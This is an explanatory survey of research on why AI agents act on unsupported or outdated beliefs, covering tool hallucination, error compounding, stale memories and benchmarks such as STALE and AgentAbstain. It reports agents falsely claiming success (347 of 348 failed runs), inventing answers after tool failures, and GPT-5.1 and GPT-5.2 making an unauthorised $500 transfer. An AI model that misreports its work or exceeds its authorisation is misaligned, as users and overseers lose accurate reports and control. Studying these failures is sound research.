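To test conditions closer to those of a working agent, Liu and colleagues asked gridworld questions in the middle of a conversation that contained each move and its result. GPT-5.5 got 27.4% wrong, compared with 40.7% when it saw the same states without the record of moves. The improvement was statistically significant for five of twelve models, and no model became significantly worse. But GPT-5.4-mini chose every move, so the experiment shows the benefit of seeing actions and their results, not of choosing the actions. Both of GPT-5.5's error rates are far above the 5.0% of the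 main test, which used different conditions.

AgentAbstain tests whether agents act only when they should, using 263 pairs of tasks generated by an automated pipeline of language models. The agent should go ahead with one task in each pair. The other task differs in one detail, such as a failed tool or a conflict between two records, that means the agent should refuse or ask. The agent scores only if it handles both tasks correctly, which a random policy would do at most 25% of the time. The 17 models tested included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest, at 59.5%, and thirteen models scored below 50%. The score also covers ambiguous instructions and high-stakes requests, so it only partly measures whether agents recognise the limits of their evidence.

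*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) reports that when tools failed or returned faulty data, 6% to 26% of runs ended with a confident invented answer. The failure began when the agent first read the faulty data and accepted it, before it had retried anything or lost track of its goal.

Agents also have difficulty learning unfamiliar rules by experiment. *AdaExploreBench* (2026) found that agents free to explore often reported rules that were partly right but incomplete. In *ScrambleToolBench* (2026), the tools had no meaningful names, so agents had to find out what each one did. The agents built a workable map of the tools but failed to use it when the environment changed. *Schema* (September 2026) reports that even the strongest models do worse than people on tests that require learning a completely new environment.

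### Acting before inspecting

For *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?*, Roig (2025) read 900 records of agents working with files, spreadsheets and databases. The records covered ten kinds of task and three models: Granite 4 Small, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek V3.1.

In one task, the agent had to find a figure in a database, and it had a tool that lists the tables and columns. Granite first guessed that the table it needed was called "orders", when the real name was "enterprise_orders". In the 13 of 30 runs where it succeeded, it read the error message, looked up the real names and tried again. In others it kept guessing. DeepSeek looked up the structure first and succeeded in all 30 runs. When instructed to use the lookup tool first, Granite also succeeded in all 30, so it could do the task once it knew the table and column names.

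A wrong table name produces an error, but Granite also guessed values inside the tables, such as "SW" for a region, and these queries ran normally and returned zero. Since zero was sometimes the correct answer, the agent had no obvious sign that it had queried a region that didn't exist.

The agents also replaced missing items with similar ones. Some questions concerned a company that was not in the database, so the expected answer was zero. DeepSeek often found that the company was missing, then chose one with a similar name and reported that company's figures. At other times it dropped the company filter and counted every company. In both cases it had correct information about the database but did not answer zero, the only answer the data supported.

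Here too, a hint to examine the database structure first and to answer zero if a company was absent raised DeepSeek's success rate from 52.9% to 87.5%. Part of that gain came from clearer instructions rather than better knowledge of the database, because the original task included no instructions for handling a missing company.

Roig also describes failures that do not come from missing knowledge. All three models sometimes multiplied order amounts by a price from an irrelevant table, even after reading the table structure. The models also ran without thinking and could each make only one tool call per turn, so these rates should not be applied to newer agents.

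### Effects that nobody checked

Newer models have better tools but still misjudge the results of their actions. *Words to World* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 and others in October 2026 on eleven kinds of task involving cameras, robot arms, laboratory equipment and household devices. Many of the tasks, including the home and LEGO assembly ones described here, were simulated.

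In the home, temperatures and device states continue to change while the agent works. Fifteen tasks had timing requirements, such as running a device for a given period. Opus 5, running in Anthropic's Claude Code, met all the timing requirements in ten of these tasks, and GPT-6 Astra, in OpenAI's Codex, did so in eight. A common failure was that the agent scheduled an action, but at a later checkpoint the device was not in the required state or the room had not reached its target. The agent could only predict the effect when it scheduled the action, and checking the device afterwards might have shown that the prediction was wrong.

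GPT-6 Astra in Codex nevertheless scored 92.4% on the home tasks overall, because that score gives partial credit. Scores also depended heavily on the program running the model. Opus 5 scored 93.6% in Claude Code but 45.1% in Factory Droid, so a low score does not necessarily mean that the model itself does not understand houses.

The LEGO tasks included cases in which bricks slipped or fell during assembly. In one, a pair of bricks drifted about 21 millimetres, and GPT-6 Astra treated the movement as minor settling and kept using the old coordinates. In another, supporting bricks had moved by roughly 66 to 73 millimetres, and Opus 5 declared the problem solved and planned to put the next brick at the original location. These examples are useful, but the reported counts can't be used as rates, because Dai and colleagues give results out of ten cases for each model, but their categories add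 up to six cases for one model and eleven for the other.

*Done Is Not Correct* (2026) counted how often agents doing computer-aided design wrongly reported a design as finished. This happened in 22 of 156 cases when the agents produced the design in one attempt, and in 5 when they had to measure the design before they could call it done.

Agents that do gather evidence can still misjudge how much they need. In another of Dai and colleagues' tasks, the agent had to identify a partly hidden object and could move the camera, with no limit on the number of views. The number of views taken was not significantly related to how much of the object was hidden. The models stopped too early on some difficult objects and kept inspecting some easy ones.

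## Reasoning steps that nothing observed supports

An agent that stops gathering evidence too early still has to write a next step, so it often guesses the missing facts. A guess does little harm unless the agent later treats it as something it observed.

### How a guess turns into a fact

Suppose a coding agent has to speed up an online shop's checkout page. Without opening the database settings, it writes in a thought that the orders are probably in PostgreSQL. They are actually in MySQL, a different database program. The thought stays in the context, and six steps later the agent drops the "probably" and writes that, since the shop uses PostgreSQL, it should add a certain kind of index. It then writes a script in PostgreSQL's dialect, installs the matching driver and creates a settings file.

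By now the guess is hard to correct. If the script cannot connect, the agent can blame a wrong password, because a dozen lines in its context are based on PostgreSQL and none mentions MySQL. If it lists the project's files, it may count the PostgreSQL settings file it created as confirmation. Giving up the belief would also mean undoing the script, the driver and the settings.

An agent can also invent an observation. Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, tested 13 older models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, on simulated calendar, weather, medical and retail tools. Depending on the model, the agent reported a tool's result without having run any tool in 0% to 42.5% of runs. The main cause was the program around the models, which let a model write a command and a final answer in one reply and then accepted the answer without running the command.

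Gurram also measured how much one wrong value increases the rate of wrong final answers. In some runs, the program changed a detail of the agent's first tool call after the agent had written it, such as replacing London with Manchester in a weather request. The agent could notice the change only from the tool's reply. Across 1,085 pairs of runs with and without the change, the share of wrong final answers rose from 52.4% to 74.5%. The increase was 44.7 percentage points among pairs in which the altered run called at least one tool and none of its calls failed. When a panel of three language models graded the same pairs, the overall increase was only 2.5 points, because the models compared each answer with a description of the task rather than the correct values.

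### The arithmetic of a long task

If an agent forms an unsupported belief at 2% of its steps, and the steps are independent, it gets through 50 steps without one with probability 0.98⁵⁰ = 0.36. The chance of at least one is therefore

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.64

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this reasoning round to ask how long a task an agent can manage. If each step is right with probability p, and a single mistake ruins the task, the agent succeeds with probability s on tasks of length

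H_s ≈ ln(s) / ln(p)

An agent that gets 98% of steps right has an even chance (s = 0.5) of completing a task of about 34 steps. At 99% the task can be 69 steps long, and at 99.9% nearly 700. A small improvement on short tests can therefore make a large difference to long tasks.

The formula assumes that the error rate never changes, that one error has no effect on the next, and that the agent never recovers. Real agents break all three assumptions. Errors may cluster, for instance, because agents guess more on some tasks than on others. Suppose four runs in five contain no unsupported beliefs, while in the fifth the agent forms one at 10% of its steps. The average is still 2% per step, but only 20% of 50-step runs are affected, with about five unsupported beliefs in each. If instead every run starts at 2% and the rate rises only after the first error, the 64% figure still holds, but the affected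 runs contain more errors than the formula implies.

An unsupported guess doesn't always make a run fail. The guess may be true, it may not affect any later action, or the environment may reject it. In the coding runs that Shan and colleagues examined, successful runs with at least one command that relied on something nonexistent averaged 3.1 such commands, compared with 5.3 in failed runs. An unsupported belief is more dangerous when the actions based on it run without an error, as when the Granite model queried a database for a region that didn't exist.

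### Errors that lead to more errors

To test whether errors are independent, Sinha and colleagues used a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt contains a list of common five-letter words, each with a number from −99 to 99. At every turn, the model receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. Nearly all the models handled the first turn almost perfectly. Yet within 15 turns, even the best model, Qwen3-32B with thinking turned off, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs.

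They then replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones, to control what share were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. A turn counted as correct if the model added the new number properly to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. Accuracy still fell as the share of earlier errors rose, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. The agent in the PostgreSQL case reasons sensibly from a false premise, whereas here the model makes new mistakes because its history is full of them. This may be because language models learn to continue a text in the most likely way, and the most likely continuation of a series of wrong answers is another wrong answer.

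The larger models Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were nearly perfect at turn 100 after a correct history, but their accuracy also dropped as errors accumulated. Turning on thinking removed this effect in Qwen3 models, which were then equally accurate at turn 100 whether their earlier answers were all right or all wrong. Their thinking text did not refer back to those answers, so the models may have ignored them without detecting that any were wrong.

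Later work shows that thinking does not always protect a model from wrong solutions in its prompt. For *Contextual Drag* (2026), Cheng, Zhu and colleagues gave eleven reasoning models one or two wrong solutions to a problem, most written by other models, and told them to check each solution before writing their own. On competition mathematics, most of the open-weight models lost around 10 to 20 points. GPT-OSS-20B fell from 51.9% to 17.5% on one set of problems after a single wrong solution. Stronger models lost much less. Gemini 3 Pro stayed at 98.8% on the same set, and GPT-5 fell from 87.5% to 81.7% on another. These sets contained only 10 to 21 problems, so small differences mean little. Telling the models outright that the solution was wrong did not restore their scores. In a number puzzle, the models' new attempts also resembled the wrong solution in structure.

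A model's own uncorrected mistakes have a similar effect in conversation. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) found that mistakes in the context lowered the performance of models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 by 38% on spatial mathematics and 40% on coding. Performance dropped by at least a further 14% as the number of repeated mistakes grew from one to five. However, small models that practised on conversations with planted errors did 43–60% better in such conversations than models that had the same training without the errors.

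It is harder to tell how often self-conditioning makes working agents fail. Sinha and colleagues read annotated records of failed runs and estimated that something similar occurred in roughly 48% of failures on ALFWorld, 33% on WebShop (a simulated online shop) and 20% on GAIA (a test for general assistants). They looked for agents that repeated earlier mistakes, but an agent can also do this because it knows no alternative. They acknowledge that judging individual steps in such tasks is subjective.

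### When the error is also in the environment

Errors in the history cause further errors, and deleting them can help when they exist only in the text. In the addition task, where an error is just a wrong total, Gemma3-12B did better when it saw only its most recent turns. But if an agent books the wrong restaurant, deleting the record of the booking does not cancel it.

Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, had GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 take over 319 unfinished planning tasks in which another model had entered a wrong value, such as the wrong venue in a weekly plan. The wrong value always stayed in the plan, and only the history varied. When the history still showed the mistake, the new models got 50% of the next few entries right. Adding a note that pointed out the mistake and gave the correct value raised this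 to 66%. When the history falsely showed that the earlier model had entered the correct value, the figure fell to 44%, even though that history contained the right answer.

One explanation is that the new model treats the entry as finished and never returns to it. This can explain only part of the loss, because nearly two-thirds of it came from other entries. The note also differed from the false record not only in accuracy, since it came as a message from the user and made clear that work remained.

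In a second experiment, Pakhomov and colleagues used AppWorld, a set of simulated everyday apps. They stopped an agent just after it had changed a database, then separately varied whether the change was actually in the database and whether the history showed success or failure. The table gives the share of tasks that each of the two models then completed.

| | History reports success | History reports failure |
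|---|---|---|
| The change is in the database | 49% | 38% |
| The change is missing | 28% | 45% |

False reports of success and of failure both did harm. A model wrongly told that a payment went through has no reason to try again, and one wrongly told that it failed may pay twice. In tasks that involved adding a record, Claude Sonnet 5 added it again in 51% of runs after a false report of failure, compared with 4% after a true report of success. The wording may explain part of this difference, because the failure message explicitly stated that no data had changed.

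### The Reasoning Trap

A model that reasons longer might also guess more if later steps build on guesses. Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Reasoning Trap* with a simple unsupported belief, that a tool exists. They chose 296 tools and had ChatGPT-4o write two requests for each. In one, the user asks the agent to use the tool by name, but the agent has no tools. In the other, the user describes a need without naming a tool, and the agent has only an irrelevant one, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. Human reviewers removed requests that a model could partly answer from memory. For every remaining request, the agent should say that the necessary tool is missing, and a language model judged whether it did.

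Yin and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, to use tools. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward. They trained two versions with the same data, reward function and settings, but only one had to write out its reasoning before acting. The table shows the results for both, along with two attempts to repair the version that reasons.

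| Model | Invented or misused tools, no tool available | Invented or misused tools, irrelevant tool available | Reward on tool-use tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| Trained without a thinking step | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
| Trained to think before acting | 90.2% | 100% | 0.45 |
| The thinking version with an added instruction | 87.5% | 98.9% | 0.44 |
| The thinking version after preference training | 55.8% | 71.4% | 0.34 |

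The thinking version almost always acted as if it had tools that it lacked. A decline in its ability to follow instructions does not fully explain this, since its score on a standard test of that ability fell only from 62.4 to 59.8. It also became better at using the tools it did have, with its score on a separate tool-calling test rising from 13.6 to 23.5.

The effect also appeared when Yin and colleagues trained the same starting model on school mathematics problems that involve no tools. Both hallucination rates rose as the model got better at mathematics. Models trained on the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a larger reasoning model, also invented tools more often than ordinary versions did. With no tool available, the rate for Qwen2.5-7B was 74.3% in the R1-trained version and 34.8% in the ordinary one. For Llama 3.1-8B, the rates were 96.3% and 62.5%.

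Qwen3 models have a switch that turns thinking on or off, so the two modes can be compared without retraining. Thinking raised the rate in all four tests, but by very different amounts. With an irrelevant tool available, the rate rose from 36.2% to 56.8% for Qwen3-8B and from 46.6% to 50.7% for Qwen3-32B. With no tool available, it rose from 4.1% to 5.4% for Qwen3-8B, which is four more requests out of 296, and from 5.1% to 8.8% for Qwen3-32B.

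Yin and colleagues looked for a cause by comparing the model's internal activity before and after the mathematics training. On a scale from 0 (completely dissimilar) to 1 (identical), similarity stayed above 0.9 for mathematics problems but fell below 0.75 in the early and middle layers for tool requests. This fits the idea that training on one skill disturbs others. But the mathematics problems resembled the training material and the tool requests did not, so the comparison alone cannot show whether training disturbs tool use in particular or any unfamiliar task.

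A simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity could also help distinguish correct from hallucinated responses. It worked best on the residual stream, which carries the combined output of earlier layers, in the later layers of the model. Its accuracy there was above 64%, compared with 50% for guessing. The signal is weak, and it shows where in the model the two kinds of response differ but doesn't explain what makes them differ.

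The added instruction not to use tools the model had not received made almost no difference. Direct preference optimization, a form of preference training, worked better. It used pairs of responses to train the model to prefer saying that a tool was missing over inventing it, and using an available tool over refusing. Invented tools became much less common, but the reward also fell, from 0.45 to 0.34. Yin and colleagues conclude that reducing hallucination unavoidably makes the agent less useful.

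### Does more reasoning cause more invention?

One weakness in comparing the two training versions is that the version that reasoned also learned far more. Its reward rose by 0.23 and its rate of invented tools by 55 points, while the other version's rose by 0.06 and 7 points. For each 0.01 gain in reward, invention therefore rose by 2.4 points with reasoning and 1.1 without. Reasoning still looks worse after this rough adjustment, but the adjustment assumes that invention rises in a straight line with reward, which it may not. Yin and colleagues saved the reasoning version every 100 training steps, so a fairer test would use it at the point where its reward matched the other version's 0.28.

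A request that names a tool the agent lacks implies that the tool exists, so some of the increase may reflect a greater willingness to go along with the user. That would still be a fault, but a different one from inventing a tool unprompted.

The claim that the trade-off is unavoidable goes well beyond the evidence, which consists of two remedies tried on one small model. *ToolRLA* (2026) describes a system that also used reinforcement learning, but its calls to nonexistent tools fell from about 8% to under 1%. The developers had also listed the valid tools in the prompt at every step, made the program reject unknown names with an error message, and included examples of recovery in the training data. They measured these steps and the reinforcement learning together, so it is unclear how much each contributed, but the result shows that such training does not always lead to more invented tool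 calls.

In *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination Escape in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Qi, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested five remedies for wrong tool choices on two small models. Each remedy reduced wrong choices under the tool descriptions used to develop it but increased them under most others, so none lowered the average rate. The models had a strong tendency to expect particular tool names, and the remedies reinforced it. Four recent, stronger models had the same weakness. They chose wrong or nonexistent tools in 4–9% of requests under the usual names, and in 20–31% after Qi and colleagues replaced the right tool with an equivalent under another name. Qi and colleagues' own method, which detects when the expected name conflicts with the current tool list and directs the model's attention to the list, cut the average rate by 23.6 points. A suitable tool was always present in these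 tests, so they do not show whether the method would help an agent report that a tool is missing.

Directly rewarding an agent for declining to answer can also make it decline too often. In *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), a search agent given even a small fixed reward for declining learned to do so 99.9% of the time.

Newer models are often good at noticing a missing tool. AgentAbstain (Liu et al., July 2026) tested eight reasons for an agent to hold back and found that this was the easiest for models to handle. When a necessary tool was removed from tasks that the models could otherwise complete, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro held back every time. GPT-5 did so in 86% of cases and GPT-5.1 in only 46%, about the same as GPT-4o, an older model that does not reason before answering. These models differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of reasoning, but the results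 show that a model can be both strong at reasoning and honest about missing tools.

Tests that vary only the amount of thinking give mixed results. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026) asked GPT-5.4 mini to fix bugs that did not exist. The model correctly left the code alone in 61.5% of runs at the lowest thinking effort and 65.8% at the highest, which was not a significant difference. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) tested instructions for robots and found that higher effort made models in the GPT-5.4 family less likely to decline impossible or ambiguous requests. Liu and colleagues found that thinking also worsened the causal predictions of two Claude models in HalluWorld.

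Studies also disagree about whether reasoning models make more factual errors. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) compared models such as DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 and found more hallucinations in the reasoning models on three tests. According to a survey, *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), one group found that hallucinations decrease when developers first train a model on worked examples and then apply reinforcement learning, while another found that they often increase even then. Reasoning can lead a model to make errors even on facts it can otherwise state correctly. *Reasoning Error from Known Fact* (2026) describes models that misstate a fact partway through their reasoning but give it correctly when asked about it separately. *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* (2026) describes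 questions that the same model answers correctly without thinking but incorrectly after thinking.

Such cases do not establish that improving reasoning generally makes models less reliable. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle*, searched 58 sources for a matched comparison in which one specific change improved reasoning and made factual statements less reliable, and found none. The effect may still exist, because their criterion was strict and concerned facts rather than missing tools. The evidence so far supports only the conclusion that some ways of training small models to reason make them much more likely to invent tools, which is narrower than the conclusion Yin and colleagues draw.

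### Does the written reasoning show why the agent acted?

The thoughts in a transcript are useful evidence of an agent's beliefs, but they may leave out what determined its action. Yu and colleagues distinguish whether the statements in an explanation are true from whether the explanation reflects how the model reached its answer. A researcher can check whether the statements are true by reading the text, but to find out whether they affected the answer, the researcher has to change something, such as a reasoning step or a piece of evidence, and see whether the answer changes too.

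In hint experiments, a researcher places a hint in the prompt and checks whether it changes the answer and whether the model mentions it. A 2026 survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, reports that reinforcement learning can make models rely more on such hints without a matching increase in how often they mention them. Similarly, an agent's reasoning could cite the files it read when its action was based on a guess about a file it never opened.

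Agents also sometimes write down a sound judgement and then ignore it. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) found that agents rarely stopped consulting a source after judging it useless. Some AgentAbstain tasks revealed a reason to hold back only after the agent had started work. In 74% of the cases where agents wrongly went ahead with these tasks, they had already seen the warning sign in a tool's output. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 sometimes acknowledged that a required check was unavailable and then made an unauthorised $500 transfer.

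Cheng and colleagues examined cases in which a model had correctly written that the earlier solution was wrong. Some models then recovered fully, but GPT-OSS-20B still did much worse than when it had never seen the solution, so the solution continued to influence its answer even after the model had rejected it. This also limits what an agent gains from writing down its state and goal before it acts, since the agent may not act on the note even when it is accurate.

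Removing evidence tests whether an agent relies on it. An agent that takes the same action with and without a record has not based the action on that record, even if its reasoning cites it. In *From Evidence to Action* (2026), agents built on DeepSeek, GLM and Qwen models had to decide whether to submit an action when a record they needed was unavailable. They submitted it in 20 to 23 of 43 cases, depending on the model. When the experimenters set out the relevant tool responses for them, this fell to between 13 and 18, although only the reduction for Qwen was statistically clear.

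## Beliefs that newer evidence has made false

An agent can also go wrong by relying on a belief that it once had good reason to hold. Beliefs can become outdated in three ways. The model's training data may describe something that has since changed, such as an old version of a software library. The agent may have stored a fact that later evidence casts doubt on, such as that a user cycles to work, when the user later mentions a broken leg. Or a record, such as a note that a cabinet is empty, may grow old without any new evidence, so the agent has to decide when to check again. In the first two cases, evidence of the change is available to the agent, but agents often fail to use it.

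### Software that changed after training

Software libraries make a convenient test because they change on known dates and a program either runs or fails. In *When LLMs Lag Behind*, Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 270 changes that Python libraries made after December 2023, such as SciPy dropping its histogram function and telling programmers to use NumPy's. They asked 11 models to write a short program for each change. Every prompt included a notice of the change, and one version of the test added the full documentation.

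With only the notice, 74.6% of the programs used the new interface, and 42.6% of those ran. Documentation raised the share that ran to 66.4%. Not all of these failures come from stale beliefs. Of the 270 changes, 97 were entirely new functions, so an older model had no belief about them to correct. Among the programs that ignored the new interface, 16.4% used the old one and 42.1% left the function out. The models, which include CodeLlama and GPT-4o-mini, are also several generations old.

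The newest documentation can mislead an agent if the project uses an older version of the library. *GitChameleon 2.0* (2025) describes a coding assistant that could search the internet but failed to write a program for a standard mathematical function. The right command depended on whether the project's version of PyTorch predated the module that now contains the function.

### When experience stops an agent from checking

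Agents learn how software works by using it, and this knowledge also goes out of date. *Experience Rot* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including DeepSeek-V4-Flash and MiniMax-M3. Each model completed a task, such as scheduling a meeting, and then got a similar task after one detail of the service had changed. In one case, the calendar's field for participants was renamed from "attendees" to "guests". The agent received a new tool definition that listed "guests", but often wrote "attendees" again. The calendar accepted the request, ignored the unknown field and stored a meeting with no participants.

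The table gives the share of second tasks that agents completed.

| Documentation | No earlier task | Earlier task on the current version | Earlier task on the old version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains the current interface fully | 88–100% | 100% | 26–49% |
| Gives the range of a value but not its meaning | 63% | 100% | 23% |

Agents with experience searched the documentation before acting in at most 6% of runs, whether or not their experience was still valid. In one run, GLM-5.3-Flash noticed that the current definition no longer listed a field but used the field anyway, writing "The tool accepted duration_minutes before. I'll do the same." The agent reported success in 347 of the 348 failed runs with full documentation.

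Telling agents that the service had changed raised their success rate only from 46% to 50%. Telling them to read the documentation raised it to 99% when the instruction was next to the request. Putting the same instruction in the system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of the context) lowered the success rate to 29%, because agents followed it in the first task but seldom in the second.

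Agents cope much better when an outdated instruction visibly fails. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (2026) tested Claude models on bug repairs in projects whose instruction files contained an outdated line, such as a test command for a folder that no longer existed. The agents recovered in 130 of 133 encounters, taking a median of two calls, and fixed the bug in nearly every run. It is obvious when a command runs no tests, whereas the calendar's reply in Xu and colleagues' experiment looked like success. Xu and colleagues' results are therefore best read as showing what happens when software changes without a visible failure.

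### STALE: changes that nobody announces

People seldom tell an assistant which of its records have become false. Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *STALE*, built a test around this problem, with 400 scenarios and 1,200 questions. In each scenario, an early statement m_o supports a belief v_o(a) about some attribute a of the user, such as how the user gets to work. A later statement m_n, combined with general knowledge K, implies that the belief is false:

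m_n ⊨_K ¬v_o(a)

Nobody in the conversation says outright that the old belief no longer holds.

Half of the scenarios contain a direct conflict, in which both statements concern the same attribute. For example, a user who lives in Seattle later talks about arranging utilities for a new Portland apartment. The other half contain a propagated conflict, in which a change to one attribute affects another. For example, a user who cycles to work every day breaks a leg playing basketball, and the injury makes the record about commuting unsafe to use.

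Language models wrote the statements, and human reviewers corrected or rejected them. Chao and colleagues then placed the two statements in separate conversations among 48 unrelated conversations, about 150,000 tokens in total. They asked the model three questions, each in a separate call.

| Test | Question in the cycling scenario | What counts as correct |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing the change | Does the user still cycle to work? | Recognising that the old record may no longer hold |
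| Resisting a false premise | Since the user cycles every day, can you plan the bike's maintenance? | Challenging the assumption or mentioning the injury |
| Acting on the new fact | Can you suggest a commute plan for this week? | A plan that suits someone with a broken leg |

The next table gives the percentage of correct answers from some of the systems. LightMem and CUPMem are memory systems that use GPT-4o-mini as their language model.

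| Conflict and test | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-27B | Gemini 3.1 Pro | LightMem | CUPMem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct: notice | 30.0 | 35.0 | 76.0 | 92.0 | 52.5 | 91.0 |
| Direct: resist | 0.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 30.0 | 1.0 | 78.0 |
| Direct: act | 11.0 | 29.0 | 39.0 | 71.0 | 23.5 | 32.0 |
| Propagated: notice | 9.5 | 9.0 | 42.0 | 69.0 | 21.5 | 89.0 |
| Propagated: resist | 0.0 | 2.0 | 3.5 | 14.0 | 0.5 | 75.0 |
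| Propagated: act | 1.5 | 17.0 | 23.0 | 55.0 | 7.5 | 43.0 |
| Overall | 8.7 | 15.7 | 31.3 | 55.2 | 17.8 | 68.0 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest of the existing systems in these tests, published in May 2026. On direct conflicts, it identified 92% of the changes when asked about them but rejected only 30% of the false premises. For example, it could detect that the user had moved, but it usually accepted questions that assumed the user hadn't.

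The question is newer than the injury, so its claim that the user cycles every day might mean that the leg has healed. Chao and colleagues chose dates on which the new fact should still matter, but a model can't be certain of this. A cautious model would therefore mention the injury and ask whether the leg has healed, and that answer would pass. The low scores show that most models did neither.

The scoring appears sound. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite judged the answers and agreed with human labels on 95.8% of 240 responses. It erred mostly by rejecting correct answers. But the test also requires a model to find two statements in a very long history, so a model with a low score might still recognize the conflict if given only those two statements.

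### Why finding the new evidence is not enough

Many agents have a separate memory that stores facts from past conversations and retrieves the ones that best match the current question. Chao and colleagues examined where this process failed in LightMem, one such memory system. LightMem retrieved the new evidence for 77.5% of the questions about noticing outdated beliefs and resisting false premises. Even when it had retrieved that evidence, it failed 56.1% of the noticing questions and 99.0% of the false-premise questions.

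The error began earlier, when LightMem stored the new statement. It retrieved the three most related entries, and these included the old fact in 60.5% of cases. It marked only 3.3% of those old entries for an update, so both versions stayed in memory with nothing to show which was current. In one scenario, a user had moved from Seattle to Austin. LightMem's model correctly reported the move when asked about it. But for a request for neighbourhood resources in Seattle, LightMem ranked the old record first and the best Austin record tenth, and the answer began with advice about Seattle.

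Similarity search favours neither the old nor the new version of a fact. Murshed (2026) showed this in *StaleBench*, using facts that changed between 2010 and 2020. For example, the cyclist Peter Sagan left Bora-Hansgrohe for TotalEnergies. A question about his current team matches both records about equally well because both contain his name. Across 468 such questions, similarity search ranked an outdated record first 53.0% of the time.

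Murshed sorted the two best matches by date, which put the current record first for 92.5% of the questions. But the models still received the old record, and one of the two models answered worse than without the sorting. In another comparison, two memory systems returned the same record first for every question, but only one had removed the outdated versions. When the text showed no dates, accuracy with the system that had removed them was 29.5 percentage points higher for one model and 65.6 points higher for the other.

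A memory system can overwrite an old record only if it detects that a new statement concerns the same fact. Murshed found that matching on full names worked for 97.2% of questions when every statement used the full name, but for only 16.9% when later statements used short forms, such as "Ebrard" for Marcelo Ebrard.

Some systems mark the old record as invalid but ignore the mark. Murshed found this in the default search of Graphiti, a widely used memory system. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) loaded five memory systems with a revoked policy and its replacement. Two returned both policies and ranked the revoked one first in every scenario. Agents that read those results took the unsafe action in more than 40% of trials.

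Handling explicit updates takes little intelligence. *Bookkeeping, Composition, or Unreachable Gold?* (2026) applied a fixed rule, always use the latest entry, to long lists in which later facts override earlier ones. On the longest list, the rule scored 88% on questions that depend on one fact, compared with 78% for GPT-5-mini. On questions that combine several facts, the rule scored 36% and GPT-5-mini scored 28%. The rule doesn't help with a propagated conflict, such as when a broken leg makes an earlier entry about cycling out of date, because the newer entry is about the leg and not about cycling.

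An agent can also lose an update when it condenses its notes. In *Supersede*, Patel (2026) asked GPT-5.4 about 78 facts that had changed during a conversation. It answered 92% correctly with the full text but 77% when it had to rely on its own notes of at most 300 characters. GPT-4.1-mini scored 28% on long conversations whether its notes were short or much longer, though Patel tested only 25 questions. Training raised a small model's score from 7 to 13 correct answers out of 78.

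### CUPMem

Chao and colleagues' own memory system, CUPMem, resolves conflicts when new evidence arrives, before anyone asks a question that depends on them. It stores facts about the user in labelled slots under ten headings, such as a "current commute mode" slot under routine and transport. If that slot lists cycling, a user's mention of a broken leg would conflict with it.

1. A language model extracts what the message reveals about the user's present condition and assigns it to a slot, here under health and mobility. It leaves out remarks that concern only the past.
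2. The system compares the new fact with what that slot already holds, and adds it, refines or replaces an existing entry, or changes nothing.
3. It then looks for older records that the change might affect. It searches the headings that the message touches directly, uses a model's common sense to pick related ones, and checks a limited number of records from the rest of memory. In this case, the injury leads it from health to transport.
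4. For each of these records, a language model decides whether to keep it, replace it, retire it or mark the current value as unknown. "Unknown" suits the commute, because a broken leg rules out cycling but doesn't reveal how the user now gets to work.
5. When a question arrives, the system identifies what the question assumes and checks those assumptions against the decisions it has already made. It bases the answer on active records and treats retired ones as history.

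CUPMem raised GPT-4o-mini's overall score from 8.7% to 68.0%, and the share of false premises the model resisted from zero to more than three-quarters. But with CUPMem, the model acted on the new fact without a prompt in only 32% of direct and 43% of propagated conflicts. Gemini 3.1 Pro, with no memory system, did so in 71% and 55%, so CUPMem's lead over Gemini in the overall score comes entirely from noticing changes and resisting false premises. Storing correct labels in memory doesn't ensure that the model will use them when it plans.

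The slots are also fixed in advance. Chao and colleagues designed them without using the test scenarios, but the slots and scenarios cover the same everyday matters, such as commuting, health and where someone lives. The score is therefore weak evidence of how CUPMem would handle a software project or a company's records. Someone would first have to design new slots for those uses.

### Assumptions that an answer leaves unsaid

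Sun and He (2026), in *When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not*, suggest a reason for the weak results on acting without a prompt. A common way to check a draft answer is to list its claims and compare each with the evidence. This can miss an assumption that the draft relies on but doesn't state. For example, a list of weekend ideas can suit Seattle without mentioning that the user lives there. When GPT-5.5 checked drafts this way, it found the outdated assumption in 88% of answers to the noticing questions and in all answers to the false-premise questions, but in only 38% of the open-ended plans.

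Their system, StateAuditor, instead starts by listing what has changed about the user, then checks whether the draft fits each current value. Before StateAuditor rewrites a draft because of a change, a program confirms that quotations for the old and new facts appear in memory and that the new one is later. The program can't tell whether the later fact overrides the earlier one, so the language model makes that judgement.

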